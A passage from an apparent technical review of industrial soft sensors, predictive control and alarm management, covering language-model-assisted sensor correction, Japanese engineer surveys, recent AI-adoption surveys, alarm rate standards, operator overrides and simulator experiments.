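ROAM cut the error on hidden changes by about 20 per cent. Nearly all of that improvement came from the numerical evidence, and about 3 per cent of it came from the language model. Swapping in other language models changed the errors by no more than 5 per cent, as one would expect if the language model matters little. It might matter more in a plant with good logs and very few reference measurements, but the study does not isolate that case.

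The safety limits reduced accuracy by far more than the language model improved it. Removing them cut the error on hidden changes from 18.3 to 5.3, because the limits restrict corrections in unfamiliar conditions, where the original soft sensor is most likely to be wrong. But removing them also made the estimates for visible changes worse than the uncorrected estimates. A rule that blocks retraining when T² is high has the same drawback, since falling back on the original model is safe only if that model still works.

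*LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) describes a second system, which uses a language model to check a soft sensor's inputs. An instrument can support another's reading only if the two don't share a source of error. If one figure is calculated from the other, for instance, they will agree even when both are wrong. Before training, the language model reads the variables' names, units and any process documents, then describes where each measurement comes from and which others could check it independently. A small numerical model uses these descriptions to estimate each reading from other instruments.

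The running system does not use the language model. When the gap between a reading and its independent estimate is larger than nearly all the gaps in the normal data, the system moves the reading part of the way towards the estimate. If many readings shift together, it treats this as a real change in the plant and avoids correcting them. In one test, 22 variables shifted at once, and the system did not correct the reading that the researchers examined.

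The system was tested on stored data from the thickener and from ladle preheating at a steel plant, and on simulated penicillin production. It cut the mean absolute error by 30.7 per cent on average in ordinary tests, and by 80.3 per cent in tests with faults such as drift or spikes added to the inputs. The second figure is for the kind of error the system was designed to remove. In the ordinary thickener tests, the improvement ranged from 2 to 21 per cent, depending on the prediction model.

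The language model seems to contribute more here than in ROAM. In the ordinary penicillin tests with one prediction model, the error was 2.71 without correction, 1.76 with checking instruments chosen by plain correlation, and 1.17 with the language model's descriptions. But with another prediction model, basic information about the variables worked nearly as well as the descriptions, with errors of 1.27 and 1.18.

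The method depends on documents that match the plant. If a technician moves a thermometer and nobody updates the documents, the system may treat the wrong instruments as independent checks and wrongly change a good reading. Engineers would need to review the documents after maintenance and keep the original readings alongside the corrected ones so that failing instruments still get repaired.

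## Surveys of process engineers

Published plant cases rarely cover companies that gave up a method or never tried it, but a questionnaire can reach them. A task force under the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public research funder, conducted the most detailed one about soft sensors in 2009. The task force had 32 engineers from industry and 12 university researchers, according to Kano's *Recent Development of Process Control Technology through Industry-University Collaboration in Japan* (2010). It sent the questionnaire to the member companies of the society's committee on process systems engineering.

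The survey received 19 or 20 answers about each control method on the list. Kano and Ogawa, who published the results, give no response rate, and companies that join such a committee probably care more about process control than most. Of the 19 that answered about soft sensors, three used them as a standard tool, seven used them without a standard, four used them occasionally and five did not use them.

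The companies counted 439 soft sensors in all. Kim reports that 15 companies contributed to this count, an average of about 29 sensors each.

| Process | Multiple regression | PLS | Neural network | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 256 | 41 | 0 | 34 | 331 |
| Reaction | 32 | 43 | 0 | 11 | 86 |
| Polymerisation | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 293 | 93 | 3 | 50 | 439 |

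Nine in ten sensors used multiple regression (ordinary least squares with several inputs), PLS or one of a few other linear methods. The exceptions were concentrated in polymerisation, where linear models fit less well. There, 8 of the 20 sensors used a neural network or a mixture of physical and statistical models. By contrast, Kano and Nakagawa (2007), in *Data-Based Process Monitoring, Process Control, and Quality Improvement*, counted research articles on soft sensors and found that neural networks had dominated since the mid-1990s.

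The totals depend heavily on who answers. A second task force under the same committee ran its own questionnaire in June 2010. *Current Status and Challenge on Soft Sensor* (Funatsu, 2016) reports that it got 21 answers but counted only 319 soft sensors, although Kano and Ogawa had just described the number as rising rapidly. One or two large companies can easily make that much difference. Distillation ranked first in both surveys, so that finding is fairly safe, but the two totals can't be used to measure growth.

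### What the engineers found hard

The 2009 questionnaire also asked about problems with soft sensors:

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy lost because the process changed | 29% |
| Work of collecting data | 22% |
| Work of building the model | 14% |
| Work of preparing the data | 7% |
| Poor accuracy from the start | 7% |
| Poor accuracy when operating conditions change | 7% |
| Difficulty in judging reliability | 7% |
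| Cost not justified | 7% |

These are shares of answers, so the top line does not mean that 29 per cent of the sensors had lost accuracy. There were probably very few answers. Five problems tie at 7 per cent, and 14 answers, with one for each of those five, would produce almost exactly these figures. If so, drift led data collection by a single answer. The broad pattern is more reliable than the ranking. Complaints about accuracy total 43 per cent, as do complaints about the work of building a model.

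Kano and Fujiwara (2013), in *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, drew three practical issues from questionnaire results, namely reliability, changes in the process, and differences between individual pieces of equipment. The 7 per cent should therefore not be taken to mean that reliability was easy to judge.

The same companies reported 305 MPC applications, compared with 197 in a 1995 count. They had bought 94 per cent of these applications from vendors. When asked about maintenance, they mentioned passing on engineering know-how most often (44 per cent), followed by responding to deterioration (33 per cent). Training operators and difficulty in tuning got 7 per cent each.

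Know-how matters so much because the plant's own engineers run the tests, fit the model and choose the limits, while a vendor supplies the software. At Mitsubishi Chemical, 15 control engineers led the MPC projects on 15 production units. When one of these engineers retires, the controller keeps running, but perhaps nobody left can explain why a limit was set at its value. Japanese industry was worried at the time about retirements in general, which it called the "year 2007 problem", and Kano and Ogawa add that control engineers were already scarce.

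Responding to deterioration is also hard, because engineers cannot tell from poor control which model is faulty. An MPC with 20 inputs and 30 outputs can contain up to 600 small models, one for each pair, and refitting them all would mean repeating the plant test. Kano describes a statistical method that identifies the faulty models from ordinary operating data. Engineers applied the method to a distillation process at Mitsubishi Chemical.

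Kano and Ogawa praise MPC for tolerating large model errors, yet the most common general complaint in the survey, at 26 per cent, was low robustness against model error. Both can be true, because a controller with a poor model may keep the column stable but respond sluggishly or hold it further from its limits than necessary, which loses much of the financial gain that justified the project.

### Faults in the physical instruments

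The instruments that engineers use to check soft sensors also have problems. In an earlier questionnaire, which Kano and Nakagawa date to 2004, the same committee asked 26 Japanese companies about problems with their hardware sensors. Upkeep made up 63 per cent of the problems: time-consuming maintenance (27 per cent), the need for calibration (21 per cent) and ageing (15 per cent). The others included insufficient accuracy (13 per cent), slow response (10 per cent) and noise (8 per cent).

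A plant that neglects this upkeep can no longer check the model. If an analyser drifts as it ages and a bias update keeps pulling the estimate towards its readings, the two will agree even though both are wrong.

Few companies used soft sensors to do without troublesome instruments. At Mitsubishi Chemical, stabilising quality accounted for 37 per cent of the purposes, saving feed and energy for 28 per cent, and improving the reliability of online analysers for 18 per cent. Reducing manual analysis and avoiding a special analyser together accounted for 7 per cent. Funatsu likewise reports few cases in which a soft sensor had led a company to take fewer samples or install fewer analysers.

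### Distrust of self-tuning control

A self-tuning controller uses operating data to estimate how the plant responds, then adjusts its gains to match. Only 2 of 19 companies used self-tuning PID control, and neither used it as standard. Kano and Ogawa call it a black box that had incurred "a vague distrust of engineers and operators".

The distrust had some technical basis. Like a recursive soft sensor, a controller that keeps re-estimating can drift towards bad settings while the plant runs steadily. An operator also can't assume that it will react to an upset as it did last month. Gain scheduling avoids both problems because an engineer chooses the settings for each operating region, such as low or high throughput, and can test them in advance. Eleven of 20 companies used gain scheduling at least occasionally.

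But Kano and Ogawa also give reasons other than opacity. Companies lacked an easy tool for adaptive control, and self-tuning performed no better than the simpler methods. The questionnaire results do not separate these reasons, so the remark about distrust reflects Kano and Ogawa's experienced judgement rather than a measurement.

MPC shows that a controller can be hard to follow and still be accepted. Operators can't work out in their heads what a controller with hundreds of variables will do next, yet 16 of 19 companies used linear MPC, which had an explicit model and visible results. Operators at Mitsubishi Chemical had held the pressure of an ethylene column constant for more than 20 years when MPC lowered it and raised production. One of them was "speechless with surprise" at how much they had lost through the old practice.

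Similar objections to opaque systems came up in 2026. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* quotes Brian Ashcraft, a control specialist at Dow, who said that operators have to turn a system off when they see it do something they can't explain, because their job is to keep the plant safe and running. Dow had tested an AI adviser that answers questions about an MPC. Dow's specialists learned little from it that they couldn't already see on their existing screens, and the company had not given it to operators because it cost too much for what it delivered. This is one company's experience with one product, but Ashcraft's complaints about poor explanations and too little benefit are close to those from 2009.

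### Methods since 2009

*Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology* (Kano, 2023) reports that many Japanese companies adopted neural networks during the AI boom of the 1990s, but most of those soft sensors later disappeared. Kano explains that linear models were good enough in a plant's narrow operating range, and that rebuilding a complicated nonlinear model whenever the plant changed was a nuisance. The three neural networks in the 2009 count fit this account, although there is no matching count from the 1990s to show how much the number fell.

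Linear regression, including PLS, was still the usual choice in oil and chemicals in 2023, but two newer methods had spread fast. Gaussian process regression gives a standard deviation with every estimate, which helps engineers judge how reliable the estimate is. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and large far from them. Between refits, though, it depends only on the inputs, as T² does, so it may not reflect an ageing catalyst.

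LightGBM, the other method, adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. It is fast and often accurate. But a standard decision tree returns a constant beyond the range of its training data, so the estimate stops responding to temperature once the column runs hotter than it did in that data.

Deep learning has made less progress. Kano cites a comparison in which simple machine learning methods matched or beat various deep networks on several benchmark problems. Lawrence and colleagues also found that deep learning has had limited industrial success. They called soft sensing the dominant industrial use of statistical and machine learning methods in this field.

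Some older methods are also now called AI. Albemarle, a specialty chemicals company, told Chemical Processing that it runs thousands of principal component models across five continents and saves more than $150 million a year through AI and analytics. Principal component analysis is the usual basis for T² and Q. In the 2009 questionnaire, such monitoring would have counted as statistical process control, which 15 of 19 companies did not use. Jonathan Alexander, who manages this work at Albemarle, said that vendors relabel existing products as AI because capital funding goes to AI. Relabeling therefore probably accounts for some of the growth in surveys of "AI use".

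The obstacles in Kano's retrospective are mostly familiar. Processes still change, and choosing a method is still trial and error. Many plants build a soft sensor but never use it for control, because they doubt its reliability. Kano also mentions shortages of staff and money and an overly conservative culture. After a change of equipment, engineers have too little new data to rebuild a model, but transfer learning has eased this old difficulty a little by letting them reuse what the old data showed. At a plant making chemical toner, it cut the time for a rebuild from 40 days to 10.

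### Surveys of 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys are larger, but few ask the people who maintain the models. The most relevant to process plants is *State of digital in process manufacturing* (2026) by IoT Analytics, a market research firm that sells the full results. It covers 120 senior people in seven process industries. Of their companies, 78 per cent used advanced process control and 38 per cent were exploring AI to optimise operations. When asked about AI in research and development, 71 per cent of respondents named high cost as a barrier. The firm's analysts consider scattered data the main technical hurdle and company culture the most underestimated one.

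Brown's survey for the software vendor Datacor, *The Truth about AI in Process Manufacturing* (2026), covered more than 250 companies with revenues under $300 million. Skills gaps, unready data and not knowing where to begin mattered more to these companies than distrust or fear. This is consistent with Ashcraft, since a company that has not chosen its first project has had little chance to distrust the result. Brown also reports that companies that complete pilots achieve their goals, but companies may have abandoned pilots that were going badly.

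The best source on change over time is *Artificial Intelligence in the German Chemical and Pharmaceutical Industry* (Daubenfeld, Hasselbach and Just, 2025), which compares answers to similar questions asked in 2020 and 2025. The share of companies using AI rose from 34 per cent of 66 answers to 76 per cent of 57. Much of the new use was office work with chatbots, and one respondent wrote that "AI is used as a toy". The rise is larger than chance would explain in random samples of that size, where each figure could vary by about 11 points either way, but these samples were not random. The researchers recruited through professional and alumni networks and LinkedIn, people from large companies were overrepresented in 2025, and research and development was the most common job in both years. The researchers call the results exploratory.

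In that survey, the main obstacles to AI shifted from organisation and budgets to technical and regulatory matters, above all IT security. This may partly reflect a change in what people mean by AI, since a language model on an outside server raises many more new security questions than a soft sensor that runs inside the control system.

Surveys of manufacturing in general are even less focused on the control room. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, commissioned a representative survey of 552 manufacturers with at least 100 employees. It found 42 per cent using AI in production and another 35 per cent planning to, but these figures include robots and machine monitoring. For *Ninety Five Percent of Manufacturers Are Investing in AI to Navigate Uncertainty* (2025), the automation vendor Rockwell Automation surveyed 1,560 people, from managers to top executives, in industries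 as different as cars and food. A company can invest in AI without having any in its plants. ICAMS (2025), a study from Auburn University, found that AI was the fastest-growing technology among US manufacturers but that most were at an early stage, held back by a lack of awareness, business cases and skills. At a roundtable of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), participants said that machine learning was widely used to design, monitor and control processes.

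The evidence does not show that worries have shifted from drift in 2009 to cost, skills and security now, because the people answering have also changed. Executives deal with budgets and vacancies, while it is control engineers who see models lose accuracy. Kano's retrospective and the interviews with plant engineers suggest that drift, reliability and explanation remain problems for those who run the models.

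### Failures that no questionnaire can count

Surveys are good evidence of which methods engineers use and which tasks they find laborious, since engineers know these things first-hand. A survey is unreliable for estimating how often models fail, because engineers cannot report failures they did not notice.

Suppose two plants each have ten soft-sensor failures a year. One runs a CUSUM on its residuals and notices eight. The other checks a sensor only when a customer complains, and notices two. On a questionnaire, the first plant would appear to have four times as many failures. The companies that did not use statistical process control in 2009 may have compared estimates with laboratory results in other ways, but their answers still depend on how closely they checked.

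To find the missed failures, somebody has to take a random sample of soft sensors, including those operators have switched off, and compare their stored estimates with reference measurements.

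## Control-room logs of alarms and overrides

A plant's control system, unlike a questionnaire, records every alarm and every switch between manual and automatic control, even if nobody noticed. The log does not record why an operator ignored an alarm or switched off a controller, so researchers need other evidence to learn the reasons.

### What counts as an alarm

*Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines an alarm as a sound or visual signal to the operator that a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition needs a timely response. A message that needs no action is therefore not an alarm. *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), treats alerts, events and prompts separately. An alert indicates a condition that is worth knowing about but needs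 no urgent action, and it goes on a different list.

Plants used to have few alarms because each one needed its own hardware. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems*, put the number at about 30 to 50 per process unit. On a modern control system, an engineer can add an alarm by typing in a limit. One 300-megawatt power unit in Shandong, China, had 1,942 variables with alarms.

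Engineers try to set an alarm's limit so that it sounds with some margin before a protective system acts. In the simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, a worsening fault may raise an alarm, then activate an interlock and finally stop the plant. Acknowledging the alarm does not change the process.

### How plants manage alarms

Three documents guide most of this work. EEMUA published the first edition of its guide, number 191, in 1999 and the fourth in late 2024. ISA-18.2 dates from 2009, and its 2016 edition is still current, although ISA has begun work on a third. IEC 62682 is an international standard adapted from ISA-18.2. Its second edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), made only minor technical changes.

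The company first writes an alarm philosophy, which sets out who is responsible for alarms, how to choose limits and priorities, and when operators may hide an alarm. A team then reviews the alarms, a step engineers call rationalisation. For each alarm, the team writes down the probable cause, what the operator should do, and what will happen if the operator does nothing. If an alarm requires no action, the team removes it or turns it into an alert. Dunn and Sands, who have both chaired ISA's alarm committee, say in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* that it is not unusual for a team to remove half of the alarms.

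An alarm's priority depends on how urgently the operator must act and on what the operator can prevent. If a tank has a high-level alarm and a working trip, ignoring the alarm leads to a trip. The team therefore judges the alarm by the consequences of a trip rather than those of an overflow, which would happen only if the trip also failed. Many plants had instead given higher priority to readings further from normal. Dunn and Sands report that some reviews changed 80 per cent of the priorities, mostly to lower ones.

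An operator can shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The control system can also suppress an alarm automatically, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump stopped on purpose. This matters because, in one survey, about 30 per cent of the alarms that had been on for more than a day came from equipment that nobody needed to run. Staff can take a broken instrument's alarm out of service under a written procedure, but some of these alarms stay hidden for years because nobody repairs the instrument.

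Engineers monitor alarm rates and compare them with the plant's goals. An audit checks whether people follow procedures, such as the one for approving changes. ISA warns that a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, much as a soft sensor drifts.

### Target rates and floods

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists these targets from the ISA and IEC standards and adds its own thresholds for poor performance. All of these targets and thresholds apply to one operator's console.

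| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms on for more than a day | Under 5 | Over 20 |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |

The average is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act, and see the process respond. Laboratory experiments with operators can test this. Dunn and Sands consider up to 6 alarms an hour acceptable, 12 about the most an operator can manage, and more than 30 too demanding, but note that not everyone agrees.

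The last target is odd because a quiet, well-run console would usually miss it. If N different alarms go off in a month, the ten most frequent must account for at least 10/N of the total, so a share below 1 per cent requires more than 1,000 different alarms.

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. If successive ten-minute periods have 3, 14, 8, 6 and 4 alarms, the flood lasts for the three middle periods, although only one of them has more than ten. When the periods are fixed, the count depends on where each one starts. If nine alarms arrive in the last five minutes of one period and nine in the first five minutes of the next, a program that counts fixed periods will miss the flood, while one that uses a sliding ten-minute window will count all 18 alarms together and detect it.

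A console can meet the 1 per cent target and still be in alarm flood for seven hours a month, probably when the operator most needs help.

### Rates in practice

Wang and colleagues collected these figures from several studies:

| Plants | Average per ten minutes | Peak per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 refineries, chemical plants, power stations and others | 2 to 33 | 72 to 625 |
| BP Oil plants | 17 to 60 | 150 to 560 |
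| Singapore refinery, abnormal operation | 76 | – |
| Power unit in Shandong, March 2014 | 119 | 342 |

Most of these rates are for a whole plant or unit, so they overstate the load on each operator if several people shared the alarms. Another study, of 29 Japanese chemical plants, divided the rates by the number of operators. Fifteen plants exceeded EEMUA's benchmark, and the worst averaged 7.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes. Kano and Ogawa report that some Japanese plants met the EEMUA average through bottom-up efforts by staff to remove unnecessary alarms.

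The Shandong unit had at least 19 alarms in every ten-minute period of the month. If one operator handled them all, the entire month was one continuous alarm flood.

A few repeating alarms often cause much of the alarm load. A chattering alarm switches on and off rapidly, usually because a noisy reading is close to its limit. One estimate attributes 10 to 60 per cent of alarms to chatter, but the average was over 70 per cent in an analysis of 75 alarm systems. At the Shandong plant, one alarm compared the hottest and coldest of 54 temperature sensors. It never stayed on for more than about two seconds, but it went off 105 times in an hour. That is an average of 17.5 times per ten minutes, which is enough to count as an alarm flood without any other alarms.

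Engineers can fix most chatter with a deadband or a delay. With a deadband of 0.1, an alarm that comes on at 8.0 clears only when the reading drops below 7.9. An off-delay of 60 seconds keeps the alarm on until the reading has been normal for that long, so a rapid burst becomes one alarm. A slow oscillation needs a different remedy. In one of the cases Wang and colleagues cite, the repeated on–off action of a control loop set off an alarm every 43 minutes, and a one-minute delay would not have reduced the number of alarms.

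These repairs reduce the average alarm rate more than they reduce floods. *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* (2015) reports that plants that review their alarms typically improve the average, but a large majority see no real improvement in floods. Process Online's *Alarming discoveries* also reports that many plants with low rates in normal operation still struggle with floods. Engineers usually choose alarm limits for a running plant, so when a unit shuts down, hundreds of variables leave their normal ranges at once, and each alarm may be correct by its own limit. Reducing floods therefore requires logic that detects a shutdown and suppresses the alarms it makes irrelevant. Engineers have to test that logic carefully in case it hides an alarm that operators need.

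### A cut of 95 per cent at Petromidia

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (July 2026) reported that the Petromidia refinery had also brought its alarm rates within EEMUA 191's recommendations. The claim comes from Emerson, which sells the software the refinery used. Before the project, operators routinely faced alarm floods, and some alarms stayed on permanently in normal operation. The refinery's staff used the software to find the most frequent alarms. They examined steady running, start-ups and disturbances, and checked proposed changes to alarm limits, priorities and suppression.

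A cut of that size is plausible, because fixing a few chattering alarms can remove most of the entries in a log. But a percentage does not show how many alarms remain. The same cut at the Shandong unit would leave about six alarms every ten minutes, six times the target for one console.

Fewer alarms make it easier to notice one that matters, but a lower count does not prove that the plant is safer. Engineers can lower the count by widening limits until the alarm comes too late, or by suppressing an alarm that an operator will need. ISA's *From Alarm Floods to Highly Protected Status* describes a plant with so many nuisance alarms that staff had kept the alarm horn disabled since commissioning, leaving operators with no audible warning.

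ProSys, another vendor, argues in Digital Refining's *Alarm floods and plant incidents* that alarm floods lead to incidents, which lead to losses. Accident investigators have often cited floods, as at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994. But a serious upset causes both danger and alarms, so floods would accompany accidents even if the floods did no harm. A comparison of equally serious upsets with many and few alarms would be stronger evidence. Without one, a refinery can still count how often operators respond in time to alarms that need action, and how often a trip occurs without a useful alarm before it. If both figures improve as the number of alarms falls, the project has probably made the plant safer.

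### How an override works

When an operator switches a PID loop from automatic to manual, the loop stops moving its valve and the operator sets the opening directly. The operator can also disconnect the MPC from one loop and type in that loop's setpoint, or switch off the whole MPC.

Engineers also limit how far the MPC can change each setpoint in one step. Suppose a soft sensor suddenly reads too high, and the MPC starts to raise the column temperature by 5 °C. If the MPC runs once a minute and can move the temperature by at most 0.2 °C each time, the change takes 25 minutes, which gives the operator time to notice. But limiting each move only delays the error, so the MPC also needs a maximum and a minimum temperature. Move limits also help when the soft sensor's estimate is accurate. Kano and Ogawa note that the optimiser in an MPC can change the setpoints suddenly by jumping from one corner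 of its permitted range to another.

A watchdog timer detects an MPC that has stopped running. The MPC adds one to a counter in the plant's control system every cycle. If the counter stays the same for, say, three minutes, the control system disconnects the MPC. The PID loops then hold their last setpoints, so the plant returns to a simpler controller automatically. A watchdog cannot detect an MPC acting on a wrong estimate, because the counter keeps changing.

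The control system also has to prevent a jump when a loop returns to automatic. Without its derivative term, a PID controller sets the valve opening u to

u = Ke + I

where e is the present error, K is the gain and I is the contribution of past errors. While the loop is in manual, the control system keeps setting I equal to u − Ke. Suppose the operator has the valve 40 per cent open, the error is 2 °C and K is 3 per cent per degree. I is then 34, and switching to automatic gives 3 × 2 + 34, or 40 per cent, so the valve stays where it is. If the controller had kept an old value of 50 for I, the valve would have jumped to 56 per cent.

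Most PID controllers in Japan also avoid a jump in output when somebody changes the setpoint. According to Kano and Ogawa, their proportional and derivative terms respond only to the measurement, so a new setpoint acts gradually through the integral term.

### How much plants use their controllers

At a large monomer plant in Japan, 90 per cent of the 190 PID controllers were in automatic mode for 30 days. Kano and Ogawa compare this with an average of about 70 per cent reported in publications from 1993 and 2001.

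The high figure overstated how well the controls worked. Operators had tuned the controllers to respond very weakly, so disturbances easily upset the process, and operators often had to change setpoints or move valves by hand. Engineers retuned 112 loops in 12 days. The standard deviation of the controlled variables then fell by 37 per cent on average, and that of the variables the controllers adjust fell by 28 per cent. Temperature fluctuations in the distillation columns dropped to between a quarter and a seventh of their previous size.

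An MPC's service factor can mislead in the same way. An operator can leave the MPC on but narrow its limits until it can hardly move anything, and the log will still count it as in service. Recording how much of the time each variable is free to move gives a better measure.

There is little public data on how MPC service factors change in the years after installation. *Keeping Advanced Process Control (APC) Performance and Maintenance*, by Ooyama, Onodera and colleagues, describes daily maintenance at Mitsubishi Chemical to keep performance high and a search for ways to detect deterioration sooner. This supports the common view that an MPC gets worse without maintenance, but it doesn't show how often operators respond by switching it off. Operators could also leave a poorly performing MPC on for months, and its service factor would still be 100 per cent.

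### Why operators override a controller

When a log shows that an operator put the reflux controller in manual, the operator may have seen a real problem, such as a sticking valve. In automatic, the controller keeps pushing a sticking valve until it jumps too far, then pushes it back, and the loop oscillates. Holding the valve still can be the right decision until someone repairs it. At Sumitomo Chemical, diagnostic software flagged valve failures in 12 of 118 loops, and four of those valves had developed problems.

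An override can also be reasonable when the controller is poorly tuned, in which case the controller needs fixing rather than the valve. Kano and Ogawa report that a wider programme of assessing and retuning PID loops at Mitsubishi Chemical reduced operator interventions and raised service factors. Operators may lack the skill to tune a controller well. On many level loops at the monomer plant, they had lowered the gain to keep the valves steady, but the valves still oscillated because the controllers reacted too quickly to accumulated error.

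Lack of training is a third explanation. The Mitsubishi operators were astonished when the MPC lowered a column's pressure, and might easily have switched it off if nobody had explained why. In the 2009 Japanese survey, 15 per cent of the answers about what made MPC succeed concerned educating operators and engineers, compared with 37 per cent for careful modelling.

Engineers can use the records around each override to distinguish these explanations. If the same operators override a loop much less after retuning, poor tuning was probably the reason. If one shift overrides it five times as often as another on the same equipment, training or habit is more likely. If technicians often find a failed instrument or valve soon after an override, the operators are probably judging well. Engineers can also keep calculating what the controller would have done while it was off, although nobody can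 be sure how the plant would have responded.

The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of how well the controller or the operators are performing. The number can fall because the controller has improved or because operators have stopped checking it. A plant that sets a target for fewer overrides may discourage operators from making the ones that prevent accidents.

### An alarm design for one soft sensor

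Suppose a soft sensor estimates the impurity in a column's bottom product every five minutes, and an MPC acts on the estimate. The laboratory analyses one sample a day. The differences between the estimates and the laboratory results have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the MPC's target is 0.3 points below the product's limit. If the estimate fails, a PID loop can hold a tray temperature instead.

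A contributor to the engineering forum thread *How do you know when a soft sensor / inferential model has silently gone wrong?* advises monitoring the inputs, their distance from the training data, and the residuals. Setting an alarm on each of these checks would soon overload the operator. A console with 30 such sensors would get about 173 false alarms a day from T² and Q alone, with 99 per cent limits, while the target for all alarms on the console is 144 a day.

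A workable design might be:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| One T² or Q value above its limit | Log it |
| T² high for an hour, Q normal | Alert, and take an extra sample |
| CUSUM or total bias correction at its limit | Alert the engineer |
| No laboratory result for two days | Alert, and ask for a sample |
| Residual below −3 standard deviations | Alert, and repeat the sample |
| Residual above +3 standard deviations | Alarm; repeat the sample and hold the bias update |
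| Repeat sample confirms an error above +3 | Alarm, and remove the estimate from closed loop |
| Q far above its limit for 15 minutes | Alarm, and remove the estimate |
| Input frozen or out of range, or estimate no longer updating | Alarm, and remove the estimate at once |

The estimate stays in use when only T² is high. This is because, on Showa Denko's ethylene column, the estimates failed in the upset that raised both statistics but stayed accurate after a new controller raised only T². If the extra sample shows a large error, the rules for residuals apply.

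A CUSUM signal goes to the engineer because a bias of one standard deviation uses only a third of the margin. The average product is still within its limit, so the operator has nothing urgent to do.

The rules are stricter for high residuals than for low ones. A residual above +3 means the product has at least 0.3 points more impurity than estimated, which may use up the whole margin, so a prompt repeat sample can save a lot of product. A residual below −3 means the column is purifying more than it needs to, which wastes energy, but the correction can wait. If the residuals are normally distributed, a high-residual alarm goes off by chance about once in 740 samples, or about once every 25 days for 30 sensors sampled daily.

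When the control system removes the estimate, the operator should get a single alarm that gives the cause and the action, such as "Impurity estimate off, bottom thermometer frozen. Column on tray temperature. Take sample." This follows EEMUA's advice that an alarm should identify the problem and indicate what to do, as summarised in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*. The control system should also suppress any high-impurity alarm that uses the same estimate, or one broken thermometer will raise several alarms.

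The alarm can have a low priority if the PID loop keeps the column stable, because ignoring it then wastes only product or energy. It needs a higher priority if a wrong estimate could push the column towards a trip. HSE asks designers to account for ordinary control failures that put more demands on the safety system.

The operator, not the computer, should put the estimate back in closed loop, after the inputs have been normal for an hour and a new sample agrees with the estimate. Otherwise the column could keep switching between the two controllers, like a chattering alarm. The MPC should start from the current temperature and approach its target in limited moves.

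Before using these rules, engineers should run them on a year of stored data and count the alarms and removals. They can then adjust the hour, the 15 minutes and the limit on Q, which are starting values. The computer should also keep calculating and storing the estimate while it is out of the loop. Engineers can then compare the estimate with later laboratory results to see whether it had failed, and how often the plant removed a good one.

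## Experiments with control-room operators

A plant's log shows when an operator switched off a controller, but often not when the fault that prompted this began. In a simulator, researchers choose the fault and when it starts, so they can measure how long people take to respond and whether better equipment helps.

### How many alarms a person can handle

The Center for Operator Performance, an Ohio consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to test alarm rates on a simulated pipeline. Strobhar and Harvey describe two experiments in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*

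In the first experiment, students dealt with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. They responded equally fast at every rate up to 10 alarms, but more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015) therefore recommends at most one alarm a minute, which is ten times the usual target for average load.

In the second experiment, working refinery operators and pipeline controllers handled 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. The pipeline operators completed six one-hour scenarios, according to *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*. The professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue formed. At 26 seconds each, 30 alarms take 13 minutes to handle, so with 30 arriving every ten minutes, about 40 would be waiting after an hour. The operators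 kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the industry's targets are conservative. But the operators had no other work, and dealing with an alarm on a simulator in 20 seconds doesn't mean solving the problem behind it. A distillation column may take an hour to settle after a correction. The experiments show how fast people can process alarms, which is an upper limit on how fast alarms should arrive in a plant.

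Removing irrelevant alarms may help mainly because the remaining alarms arrive more slowly. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* describes an experiment in which 2, 6 or 10 per cent of alarms were relevant, and alarms appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The pace affected how well people detected the relevant alarms, but the percentage of alarms that were relevant did not. Even the slowest pace was 75 alarms in ten minutes, so the result applies to alarm floods rather than to a normal shift.

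### Better alarm displays

Grouping alarms by priority instead of listing them by time improved the students' performance by about 40 per cent at the highest alarm rate, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. Eighty per cent of the professionals preferred the grouped display, but it helped them less, perhaps because only 5 per cent of their alarms were high-priority, compared with a third of the students'. A professional who received 30 alarms in ten minutes saw one or two high-priority ones, while a student who received 10 in the same time saw about three.

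*Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of alarm displays by the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, another industry group, with 45 working operators from four plants at Sasol's Secunda site in South Africa. The operators used either a traditional alarm list or one of two displays that gave an overview of the alarms in each equipment area, one arranged by equipment and the other by time. In six simulated floods, which averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, they had to identify where the problem was, which alarms mattered and what was wrong. They did not have to control the plant at the same time.

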